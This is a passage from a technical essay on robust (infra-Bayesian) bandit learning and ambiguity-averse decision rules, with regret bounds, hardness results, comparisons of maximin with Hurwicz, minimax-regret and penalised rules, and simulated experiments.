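2. The adversary sees the arm and picks any distribution $P_t$ from $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$, where $r$ is a function it already knows.

The adversary can pick a different distribution each time and can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. It stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, so there needn't be a real opponent. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the value of an arm and the value of a hypothesis as

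$$\underline{v}(x; h) = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,\cdot)] : P \in h(x) \,\big\}, \qquad V_h = \max_x \underline{v}(x; h).$$

The first is the arm's lower expectation and the second is the best guarantee that any arm offers. The learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

Regret can be negative if the adversary is less hostile than it could be. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, since its average shortfall per round then approaches zero. For example, if the regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

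Kosoy illustrates the game with a small city. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day, the learner sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green, then counts the traffic. The average numbers of leisure trips and of trips on the crossing road are constant but unknown. Nobody can predict how people will split their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights.

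Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. If the light is red for $r$ of those seconds, a driver has an $r/60$ chance of having to stop and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average, so the expected wait is $r^2/120$ seconds. If the light is red for 20 seconds on the way to the beach and 40 on the way to the cinema, the expected waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds, and in the worst case everyone goes to the cinema. The learner therefore does best to give both leisure roads the same red time, so that the average wait doesn't depend on how drivers split between them.

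The right setting still depends on the two unknown averages. If leisure trips and crossing trips are equally common, a 40-second red light for leisure drivers gives the best guarantee, because drivers on the crossing road have to pass two lights. If leisure trips are eight times as common, the best red time is 12 seconds. The learner can find out how common each kind of trip is by counting cars, without having to predict how people choose between the beach and the cinema.

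### Optimism between hypotheses

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that the observations haven't ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guarantee and plays the arm that offers this guarantee until the average outcome shrinks the list substantially, then picks again. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens under it.

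Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees 0.6 and the most optimistic one left on the list guarantees 0.7. If the outcomes are consistent with the optimistic hypothesis, the learner is earning about 0.7 or more, so it has no regret even if the hypothesis is false. If they aren't, the learner can discard the hypothesis, so it doesn't earn too little for long.

Kosoy proves that the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, under four conditions:

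- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm, not the rest of the distribution.
- The restrictions are equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8 on average".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply. Convexity ensures that the average reward is at least the reward for the average outcome.
- A finite number of unknown parameters describes the hypotheses, and they enter the equations linearly.

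The bound depends roughly on the square of the number of parameters, but not on the number of arms, which can be infinite. It also gets worse if the equations meet the edge of the outcome space at a shallow angle.

The second condition is a serious restriction. "This arm's average reward is at least 0.7" is an inequality, and Kosoy reports that simple classes of such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds. A learner that sees only its reward is therefore much worse off than one that also sees how the reward came about. In the city, the learner needs the traffic counts as well as the total waiting time.

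Learning can be much faster if the hypotheses are clearly separated. Suppose that whenever a wrong arm looks best under a too-optimistic hypothesis, that hypothesis's predictions for the arm differ from the true hypothesis's by at least some fixed amount. The agent then detects a mistaken choice quickly, and Kosoy shows that regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory beyond these linear problems. Their learner forecasts the outcome of each arm and chooses among the arms at random, with odds that limit its regret under every hypothesis that the forecast closely fits. They define a number that measures how much regret remains even with the best odds. If that number falls fast enough as the fit becomes tighter, and the learner can make good enough forecasts, the regret grows more slowly than $T^a$ for some $a < 1$. No algorithm can achieve this if the number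 falls too slowly.

For a finite class, the forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which every hypothesis has its own bettor. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep conflicting with it, its bettor makes a steady profit, which can't continue once that bettor holds nearly all the wealth. The odds must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis. For this part of the learning, the penalty for a large class grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as in Bayesian updating.

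A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still mislead the learner. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis gains nothing, but the learner will expect too much from the arm. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

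Their bound for Kosoy's linear problems grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. They also cover problems in which the learner's actions change the state of the world during an episode, as when a robot moves through a building with people in it. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}.$$

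The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$ but depended much less on the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put the rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy also note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

### How hard the computation is

A regret bound limits how much experience a learner needs, but using that experience may still take an impossible amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak looked for robust bandits that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

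An agent that keeps ambiguity can still learn in at least one linear case. The arms fill a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. The equations must allow some outcome for every arm, and their set of solutions must not come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball.

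The learner keeps a region of the combinations of arms and average outcomes it considers possible, rather than a list of hypotheses. The region is shaped like a stretched ball. It starts small, so the learner begins with the optimistic assumption that the adversary can do very little. The learner picks the arm with the best guarantee within this region and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The learner never needs to learn about moves that the adversary could make but doesn't.

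In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner plays each arm for a fixed block of $n$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first term comes from the few blocks in which the learner turns out to be wrong, and the second from random noise in the remaining blocks. The best choice of $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of the same order. The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes look bad enough, which lowers the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from roughly 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

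No algorithm can do much better than $\sqrt{T}$ here, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case, which have a lower bound of that order.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time solution would also give one for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general shape with flat faces, or if the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis are multiplied together in the equations.

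The simplex result matters most in practice, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In all three cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding that arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. These results concern worst cases as problems grow, so they don't rule out good solutions to small problems or good approximations.

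### Robust and agnostic guarantees

Learning theory usually handles non-realizability with *agnostic learning*. The learner assumes nothing about the environment and aims to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. In bandit problems, the usual benchmark is the single arm that would have earned the most over the same rounds.

The agnostic guarantee is stronger where it is available. Let $x^*$ be the arm with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. It would have earned at least $V_{h^*}$ on average in every round, whatever the adversary chose, so the best arm in hindsight would have earned at least $T\,V_{h^*}$ in total. A learner with low regret against the best arm in hindsight therefore also has low regret against the robust benchmark. Kosoy and Pathak note that a standard agnostic algorithm already solves the robust problem when the number of arms is finite.

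The agnostic benchmark can also be much higher. In the slot-machine example where arm 1 always paid 0.9 and the true hypothesis guaranteed only 0.5, an agnostic learner would have to earn about 0.9 per round.

But this guarantee is often out of reach. In bandit problems, the agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class. With a million policies and a million rounds, the bound is $\sqrt{10^6 \times 10^6}$, or a million, which guarantees nothing if each reward is at most 1. Infinite classes generally have no useful guarantee without further assumptions about how rewards vary from arm to arm. In the city, a tiny change to a light might make many drivers switch from the beach to the cinema, so the agent can't assume that rewards vary smoothly. Kosoy's robust bound still applies. For problems with changing states, Appel and Kosoy cite a result in which regret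 against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode, while their own bound grows only in proportion to it.

The robust guarantee holds only if at least one hypothesis in the class is true, though that hypothesis may be partial. An agnostic guarantee doesn't depend on any hypothesis being true. A designer can add the hypothesis that anything can happen, which is always true. If the enlarged class is still learnable, the learner always has some guarantee, but it may be no better than the payoff of the safest arm.

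Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, repeatedly play a zero-sum game. If Alice assumes that Bob uses a strategy from a known class, the strategy that does well against that whole class may lie outside it. If Bob reasons the same way, at least one of them will face an opponent that their hypotheses exclude. Alice avoids this problem if her hypotheses describe only the payoffs and leave Bob's behaviour open. She can then learn the payoffs and earn about as much per round as she could guarantee if she had known them from the start. However, if Bob plays badly, she can have zero regret without ever taking advantage of his mistakes.

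## Must a union be judged by its worst case?

Maximin is only one way to act on a union, and an agent could be less cautious with the same hypotheses. Bewley's rule leaves the safe act and the bet on A unranked, which doesn't help an agent that has to choose. The rules in the table rank every pair of acts, but they disagree about this pair. The table covers the case where these two acts are the only options and the agent can't randomise.

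| Rule | What the agent needs besides the set | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing | Safe act |
| Hurwicz's rule | A weight $a$ on the worst case | Bet if $a$ is below 0.6 |
| Minimax regret | The full menu of acts | Bet |
| Smooth ambiguity, with a square root | Weights on the hypotheses and a transformation of values | Safe act |
| Penalised worst case | A central prior and a penalty parameter $\lambda$ | Safe act if $\lambda = 1$, bet if $\lambda = 2$ |

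### Counting the best case as well

Hurwicz's rule combines an act's lowest and highest values:

$$a \min_i h_i(f) + (1-a)\max_i h_i(f).$$

The bet on A is worth $1-a$ and the safe act is worth 0.4 for any $a$, so the agent bets if $a$ is below 0.6. Maximin is the case $a = 1$. Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in a three-page note in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was chiefly interested in the wider family of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst cases, where the weight on the worst case could, for instance, change with the gap between the two.

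Hill points out that this rule can accommodate people who prefer an unknown urn when a win is unlikely. If $a = 0.7$ and the unknown urn could have any proportions, a bet on one colour is worth 0.3. If the known urn has two colours in equal numbers, the same bet is worth 0.5 there, so the agent prefers the known urn. With ten colours in equal numbers, the bet is worth only 0.1 there, so the agent prefers the unknown urn.

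*A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* argues that using Hurwicz's rule with anything but equal weights would be irrational. An agent with equal weights ($a = 0.5$) takes the bet on A. But in Ellsberg's urn it values red and black at 1/3 each, and "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" at 2/3 each, so it has no preference for known odds. That preference was one of the main reasons for leaving Bayesian averaging.

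The rule's main weakness is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses. One act yields 1 under a single hypothesis and 0 under the rest, while another yields 1 under 99 of them and 0 under the last. The rule assigns both acts the value $1-a$.

The weight $a$ is also hard to separate from the set of probabilities. With only two hypotheses, an agent that uses $a = 0.7$ and allows every probability of A makes the same choices as a maximin agent that allows only probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7.

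### Minimising regret

Minimax regret was Leonard Savage's own candidate for problems of this kind. Here an act's regret under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best available act under that same hypothesis, and the agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_f \max_i \Big[\max_g h_i(g) - h_i(f)\Big].$$

The safe act earns 0.6 less than the bet if A is true, and the bet earns 0.4 less than the safe act if B is true. The largest regret is therefore 0.6 for the safe act and 0.4 for the bet, so the agent bets. If it can randomise and bets with probability $q$, its regret is $0.6(1-q)$ under A and $0.4q$ under B. These are equal at $q = 0.6$, where the largest regret is 0.24.

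The rule needs no weights. As noted earlier, the original meteor hypothesis doesn't affect its choice, and the rule handles the version with the day of goodbyes better than maximin does. The short call home has a largest regret of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary day and 0.7 for a whole day of goodbyes, so the agent makes the call and carries on with the day.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent doesn't take can change its choice. Suppose the agent can't randomise, and somebody adds the bet on B to the menu. The best act under B now earns 1 instead of 0.4, so the largest regret of the bet on A rises to 1. The bet on B also has a largest regret of 1, while the safe act's stays at 0.6. The agent therefore switches from the bet on A to the safe act.

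### Weights with an aversion to spread

An agent can also use weights and still dislike ambiguity. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, transform the value of an act under each hypothesis before they average. Converted back to the original scale, the act's value is

$$\varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \varphi\big(h_i(f)\big)\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If $\varphi$ flattens out as values rise, the agent dislikes acts whose expected value varies between hypotheses.

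If $\varphi$ is the square root and A and B have equal weights, the bet on A has an average square root of 0.5, which squares to 0.25. The agent therefore takes the safe act, and would bet on A only if A's weight were above about 0.63. In the case of the lone dissenting forecaster, the same rule gives the ticket on rain a value of about 0.72, just below its plain average of 0.74.

Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate what an agent believes from how it feels about ambiguity, which a maximin agent's set mixes together. In the smooth model, an economist can keep the weights fixed and change only $\varphi$. For example, with $\varphi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$ and equal weights, the bet on A is worth 0.38 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$. The value approaches 0 as $\alpha$ grows, so maximin is the limiting case of extreme ambiguity aversion.

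This rule requires weights again, so an agent with no grounds for choosing them can't use it. Klibanoff and colleagues derived the weights from an agent's preferences among bets on which probability distribution is the right one, and such bets may be impossible to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, based the rule on preferences among ordinary acts instead. Hill objects that if the weights already express everything the agent believes, it is odd for thin evidence to affect its choices only through $\varphi$, which is supposed to be a matter of taste.

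### Penalising distant possibilities

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a worst case with soft edges. The agent starts from one prior $q$ that it half trusts, and then considers every other distribution $p$ at a price:

$$\min_p \big\{\mathbb{E}_p[f] + \lambda\, R(p\,\|\,q)\big\}, \qquad R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The quantity $R$ is the relative entropy, which is 0 if $p$ equals $q$ and grows as they move apart. A high $\lambda$ heavily penalizes distant distributions, so the agent mostly trusts its prior, while a low $\lambda$ makes the agent guard against bad outcomes under distributions further from that prior.

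Suppose $q$ gives A and B probability 0.5 each. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum for the bet on A occurs where A has probability of about 0.27. The penalty there is 0.11, so the bet is worth 0.38 and the agent declines it. With $\lambda = 2$, the minimum moves to a probability of 0.38 with a penalty of 0.06, so the bet is worth 0.44 and the agent takes it. The agent switches from declining to taking the bet at a $\lambda$ of about 1.22.

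The smooth rule gives these values when $\varphi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$ and $\alpha = 1/\lambda$. The two rules are the same calculation here, and both need a prior.

The penalised rule's choice depends on the size of the stakes. If we divide every payoff by ten, the agent with $\lambda = 1$ values the bet at 0.049 and the safe act at 0.04, so it now bets. Some caution about large stakes seems reasonable, but this dependence means that $\lambda$ has no meaning apart from the units of payoff, and the rule doesn't specify what value a designer should use.

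The agent also has to decide which probabilities it doubts. In Ellsberg's urn, if it starts with a probability of 1/3 for each colour and penalises departures from that, it treats all colours alike and so does not prefer red to black. If it instead starts with a symmetric prior over the urn's compositions and penalises departures from that prior, the bet on red keeps its value of 1/3 and the bet on black falls below 1/3.

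### When every model is wrong

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, replaced the single prior with a set $Q$ of models that have no weights. The models might be the existing climate models, for instance, in the hands of a policy maker who suspects that none of them is exactly right. In its most tractable form, their rule values an act at

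$$\min_p \big\{\mathbb{E}_p[f] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q)\big\}.$$

The penalty now depends on the distance to the nearest model. Suppose the probabilities of A in the set range from 0.45 to 0.55. Maximin assigns the bet on A a value of 0.45, which is high enough to accept. The new rule with $\lambda = 2$ assigns it 0.39, which is too low. The original union of A and B gains no extra protection, because each hypothesis there assigns the other a probability of 0, which makes the relative entropy penalty infinite.

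Maximin is the case where $\lambda$ is infinite, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a maximin agent as one that dislikes not knowing which model is right but has no fear that all of them are wrong. This description fits infra-Bayesian agents awkwardly, because their designers adopted maximin on the grounds that no complete hypothesis was likely to be right. Infra-Bayesians can answer that each hypothesis includes this doubt by leaving open whatever the agent can't model. That works for gaps the agent knows about, but a penalty also covers small errors in the parts of a model that the agent thought it understood.

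Their axioms also show where the minimum comes from. The agent has two rankings of acts. The mental ranking places one act at least as high as another only if it is at least as good under every model. The behavioural ranking has to compare every pair. *Consistency* requires the behavioural ranking to follow the mental one wherever the mental one compares two acts. *Caution* requires the agent to choose a sure payoff over an uncertain act unless the mental ranking puts the act at least as high.

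We can apply both axioms to the bet on A, without penalties. The bet is at least as good as a sure 0 under both hypotheses, so by consistency it is worth at least 0. Any positive sure payoff is better than the bet under B, so by caution the agent takes the sure payoff. The bet is therefore worth exactly 0, its worst case. An agent that accepts consistency but not caution can combine the hypotheses in less extreme ways, such as averaging. The minimum depends on caution, an assumption about attitude that someone can reject while keeping the set.

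One version without caution puts weights on models that the agent believes to be false. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each weight as the agent's belief that its model is the closest in the set to the truth. If there are no ties, exactly one model is the closest, so the weights can sum to one. This may also answer readers who asked how anyone could weight incomplete hypotheses, though which model is closest can depend on how closeness is measured.

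### Dropping implausible hypotheses

A cautious agent can also keep maximin and shrink the set. Under a rule called Alpha Cut, the agent drops every hypothesis that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the highest probability any hypothesis gave it, then conditions the rest on the evidence. At $\alpha = 0$ it keeps every hypothesis that the evidence hasn't refuted, and at $\alpha = 1$ it follows the maximum likelihood rule. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* examines Alpha Cut as a way to repair updating for sets of distributions.

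The rule can also prevent belief inertia. Suppose the agent allows every fixed bias of a coin and uses $\alpha = 0.05$. After three heads in a row, the lowest bias it keeps is 0.37. After four, the lowest is 0.47, so the agent will take a ticket on heads over a safe 0.4.

In the two-hypothesis bet, suppose independent witnesses each report the truth with probability 0.8, and all of them report A. The likelihood of B relative to A falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent drops B after the third report, and the value of the bet on A jumps from 0 to 1. Averaging with equal initial weights would raise it gradually, from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98. If B is true, the agent has a 0.008 chance of hearing three false reports and dropping the true hypothesis.

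The agent needs no prior weights for this, but it needs a cut-off and has to keep overfitted hypotheses out of the set. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence has a likelihood of 1, while the fair coin has a likelihood of $2^{-100}$, so the agent would discard the fair coin. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis that anything can happen includes a hypothesis like this for every sequence, so an agent can't safely apply the cut-off to its members.

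Hill instead favours using a larger set of distributions when more is at stake. The agent's sets are nested, and the larger ones reflect only the judgements it holds with more confidence. For example, it might accept a small bet using the probability range 0.45 to 0.55, but decline a large bet at the same odds using the range 0.35 to 0.65. Hill argues that the nested sets represent only the agent's beliefs, while its caution determines which set it uses for given stakes.

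### What the worst case guarantees

Kosoy defends using the worst case because it guarantees a patient agent a minimum level of earnings when the agent's class of hypotheses is learnable and one of them is true. Best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee. An agent that goes by the best case values the bet on A at 1, but that value doesn't indicate what the agent will earn if B is true.

This is a strong argument against pure optimism, but Hurwicz's rule partly survives it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and some available act guarantees $m$, the act that Hurwicz's rule selects guarantees at least

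$$\frac{m - (1-a)}{a}.$$

With $m = 0.4$, this is 1/3 at $a = 0.9$ and 0 at $a = 0.6$, so a mostly pessimistic agent keeps most of the floor.

Kosoy has also asked which rules allow learning in the earlier sense, with each rule's own score in place of the lower expectation. In a broad class of environments where the agent can always get back to any state, maximin allows learning, but so does Hurwicz's rule for every $a$. Some other rules don't, such as adding the maximin scores for two different reward functions. She left open whether any continuous rules allow learning besides Hurwicz's and those under which extra ambiguity never lowers the score.

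She has also shown that maximin can reproduce any single choice made under Hurwicz's rule if we change the set. To build the new set, we mix each member of the original, with weight $a$, and the member under which the chosen act does best, with weight $1 - a$. For $a = 0.5$ and the bet on A, the new set contains the probabilities of A from 0.5 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected value is 0.5 and maximin selects it. But this set depends on the menu, as the least favourable prior did, and it favours the hypothesis the agent would like to be true.

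The penalised worst case has a guarantee of its own. If an act has the value $V$ under Hansen and Sargent's rule, then for every distribution $p$

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] \ge V - \lambda R(p\,\|\,q).$$

The floor falls gradually as the truth moves away from the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, the bet on A has a floor of 0.36 if the true probability of A is 0.4, and no useful floor if A is impossible. Infra-Bayesian agents can already represent this rule, because each $p$ can enter their set as an a-measure with scale 1 and an offset equal to the penalty, so Kosoy's argument supports the rule too.

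Minimax regret also provides a guarantee, but it limits missed gains instead of losses. The earlier ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1, and the agent can't model the odd bits. If the agent declines and the bit is 1, it misses a profit of 0.55. If it buys and the bit is 0, it loses 0.45. To minimise its largest expected regret, the agent buys with probability 0.55, which limits that regret to 0.2475 either way. If the bits are all 0, this policy loses 0.2475 per ticket on average, while a maximin agent loses nothing. More data can't remove the regret in the worst case. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.45, buying and declining both fall short of perfect foresight by 0.2475 on average, whatever the agent has seen.

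## What have experiments shown about the benefit and the cost?

A guarantee limits how badly an agent can do, but we can't learn from it how much the agent gives up in return. Simulations can measure both, at least in small artificial problems. In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues compared their cautious infra-Bayesian prototype with Bayesian agents, and the prototype avoided very large losses. In other simulations, where players bet on a coin of unknown bias, the cautious players did worse than an ordinary Bayesian. Much of the difference comes from the priors the experimenters gave the agents.

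### A trap on the better arm

In the *trap bandit* of Aryal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at the start which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap, and each pull of it has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The other arm is harmless in both kinds of world.

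The union agent has an ordinary prior over the two arrangements of the arms within each kind of world, but it has no weights for safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents have the same prior over the arms and a prior probability of either 1% or 99% that the world is risky. All the agents in the table are greedy, meaning they pull whichever arm currently has the higher value. Regret here is how far an agent's expected payoff falls below that of the best policy for an agent that knows the actual world.

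| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Union of safe and risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Union of safe and risky | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The paper doesn't state how likely a catastrophe is or how many rounds each run has, but its numbers fit a 1% chance per pull and 100 rounds. The arithmetic below depends on that inference. Pulling the trap would then be worth $0.7 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9.3$ on average, 9.6 less than the harmless arm. A regret of 9.6 would correspond to one pull of the trap, and a regret of 960 to a hundred pulls.

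The catastrophe rates fit too, since an agent that pulls the trap 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 65% in the table. The Bayesian with the 1% prior seems to keep pulling the trap until it loses 1,000, then switch arms because it knows that the world is risky. Such an agent would have an even chance of a catastrophe within 69 pulls, which is close to the 63.5 pulls that correspond to the median regret of 609.6.

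Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. This adds some exploration, but it barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was 595.2. With the correct 99% prior, median regret was 28.8, which was worse than the greedy agent's.

To explain these results, suppose an agent thinks arm 1 is the better-paying one with probability $q$. Arm 1 is then worth $0.3 + 0.4q$ if the world is safe and $0.3 - 9.6q$ if it is risky. The risky value is never higher, so it is the worst case, and it falls as $q$ rises. The union agent therefore picks the arm that is less likely to be the better-paying one. It learns from its winnings which arm pays less, and then stays with that arm.

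A Bayesian who gives risk a probability of $r$ values arm 1 at

$$0.3 + (0.4 - 10r)\,q.$$

If $r$ is below 4%, this rises with $q$ and the Bayesian chooses the better-paying arm. If $r$ is above 4%, it falls with $q$ and the Bayesian avoids that arm, as the union agent does. A Bayesian with equal weights on safe and risky worlds would therefore have made the same choices as the union agent. Even after 100 pulls of the trap without a catastrophe, its probability that the world is risky would have dropped only from 50% to about 27%, still well above 4%.

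The large benefit therefore appears only against a Bayesian whose prior on risk is below 4%, in worlds where risk is much more common than that. Aryal and colleagues describe the 1% prior as severely misspecified, and they report that the Bayesian with the correct prior did as well as the union agent. Their result does support the modest claim that the union agent behaved cautiously without anyone having to estimate how common risky worlds are, and badly underestimating this can lead to large losses.

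The same agent's caution lowers its reward when most worlds are safe. In a safe world, each pull of the lower-reward arm adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose that arm in 99 of 100 rounds. With 1% of worlds risky, an agent that has identified the higher-reward arm can expect $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ per pull from it, even allowing for the trap, while the union agent gets 0.3 from the other arm. A Bayesian with a 99% prior on risk would do about as badly here, though Aryal and colleagues didn't include one in the mostly safe worlds.

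We estimate that the union agent does better on average than the Bayesian with the 1% prior if more than about 6% of worlds are risky, since it loses about 39 more in a safe world and about 600 less in a risky one. The break-even share is above 4% because the reckless Bayesian stops pulling the trap after its first catastrophe. Someone who can say with confidence whether the true share is above or below 6% doesn't need the union, but others may accept an extra loss of 39 to avoid one of 600.

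The result also depends on which worlds the designer puts in the union. Suppose we add a third kind of world, in which the poorer arm is the trap. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, the worst case is −9.3 for that arm and −9.7 for the poorer one. If it has to pick one arm, it now picks the better-paying one, which is the trap in every risky world of the experiment. With a private coin, it would choose each arm half the time, for a worst case of −4.5, and would still pull the trap in about half the rounds. The agent in the experiment did well because its union included worlds where the better-paying arm is the trap and left out worlds where the poorer arm is, which never occurred in the experiment.

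### Arms with unknown and changing odds

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues uses the two arms from the earlier example, with reward probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The probabilities can change every round by an unknown and possibly hostile process, so there is nothing to learn. The union agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round.

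Each Bayesian agent in this experiment is certain of one corner of the allowed region. An agent certain that arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4 pulls arm 1 forever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would lead to arm 2 instead, but argue that the ranges alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use. That is true, but the experiment compares the union agent with a Bayesian whose prior is arbitrary and completely confident, which few Bayesians would recommend.

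They report that the union agent has the lower worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the better arm in the actual environment. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has its highest regret, 0.3 per round, when the reward probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has its highest regret, 0.5 per round, when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

However, an agent trying to keep this regret low could do better than either. If it pulls arm 1 with probability $q$, its regret is $0.3(1-q)$ in the first environment and $0.5q$ in the second. Both equal 0.1875 when $q = 0.375$.

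| Policy | Guaranteed reward per round | Largest regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Always arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1 with probability 0.375, otherwise arm 2 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

Minimax regret selects the mixed policy, which guarantees 0.0375 less reward per round than maximin but lowers the largest regret by 0.1125. No policy guarantees more than maximin's 0.4, but maximin isn't designed to limit regret and sometimes does so badly. For example, if arm 1 gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and arm 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.5, maximin would still choose arm 2. Its largest regret would be 0.5, compared with 0.2 for arm 1. The lower worst-case regret in the experiment comes partly from the ranges that Aryal and colleagues chose.

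The agent also keeps pulling arm 2 if arm 1 yields more in every round. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile process could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. But with only two arms, an agent can protect itself while giving up less reward. The standard agnostic learners mentioned earlier earn nearly as much in the long run as the better single arm would have earned over the same rounds. Since arm 2 never yields less than 0.4 on average, such a learner also earns close to 0.4 per round or more, whatever the process does. If arm 1 always yields 0.7 and arm 2 always yields 0.4, it earns close to 0.7. The union agent does earn its 0.4 from the first round, while a learner has to spend some rounds trying both arms. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

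### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The same agent also faced Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the open box and 10 or nothing in the closed one. It could choose any probability $p$ of taking only the closed box. The predictor sees $p$ but not the agent's actual choice, and its accuracy $\alpha$ runs from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. It predicts "closed box only" with probability

$$p\,(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

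The agent receives 10 whenever the predictor makes that prediction, and a further 1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected payoff is therefore

$$10\,\big[p\,(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\big] + (1-p).$$

Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by $20\alpha - 11$, so the agent should take only the closed box if the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and both boxes if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking only the closed box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

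This tests whether the agent can use a hypothesis in which the prediction depends on its policy. It doesn't compare unions with averages, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and so had only one hypothesis. With one hypothesis, the average and the minimum are the same. A Bayesian can also use such a hypothesis and would make the same choices.

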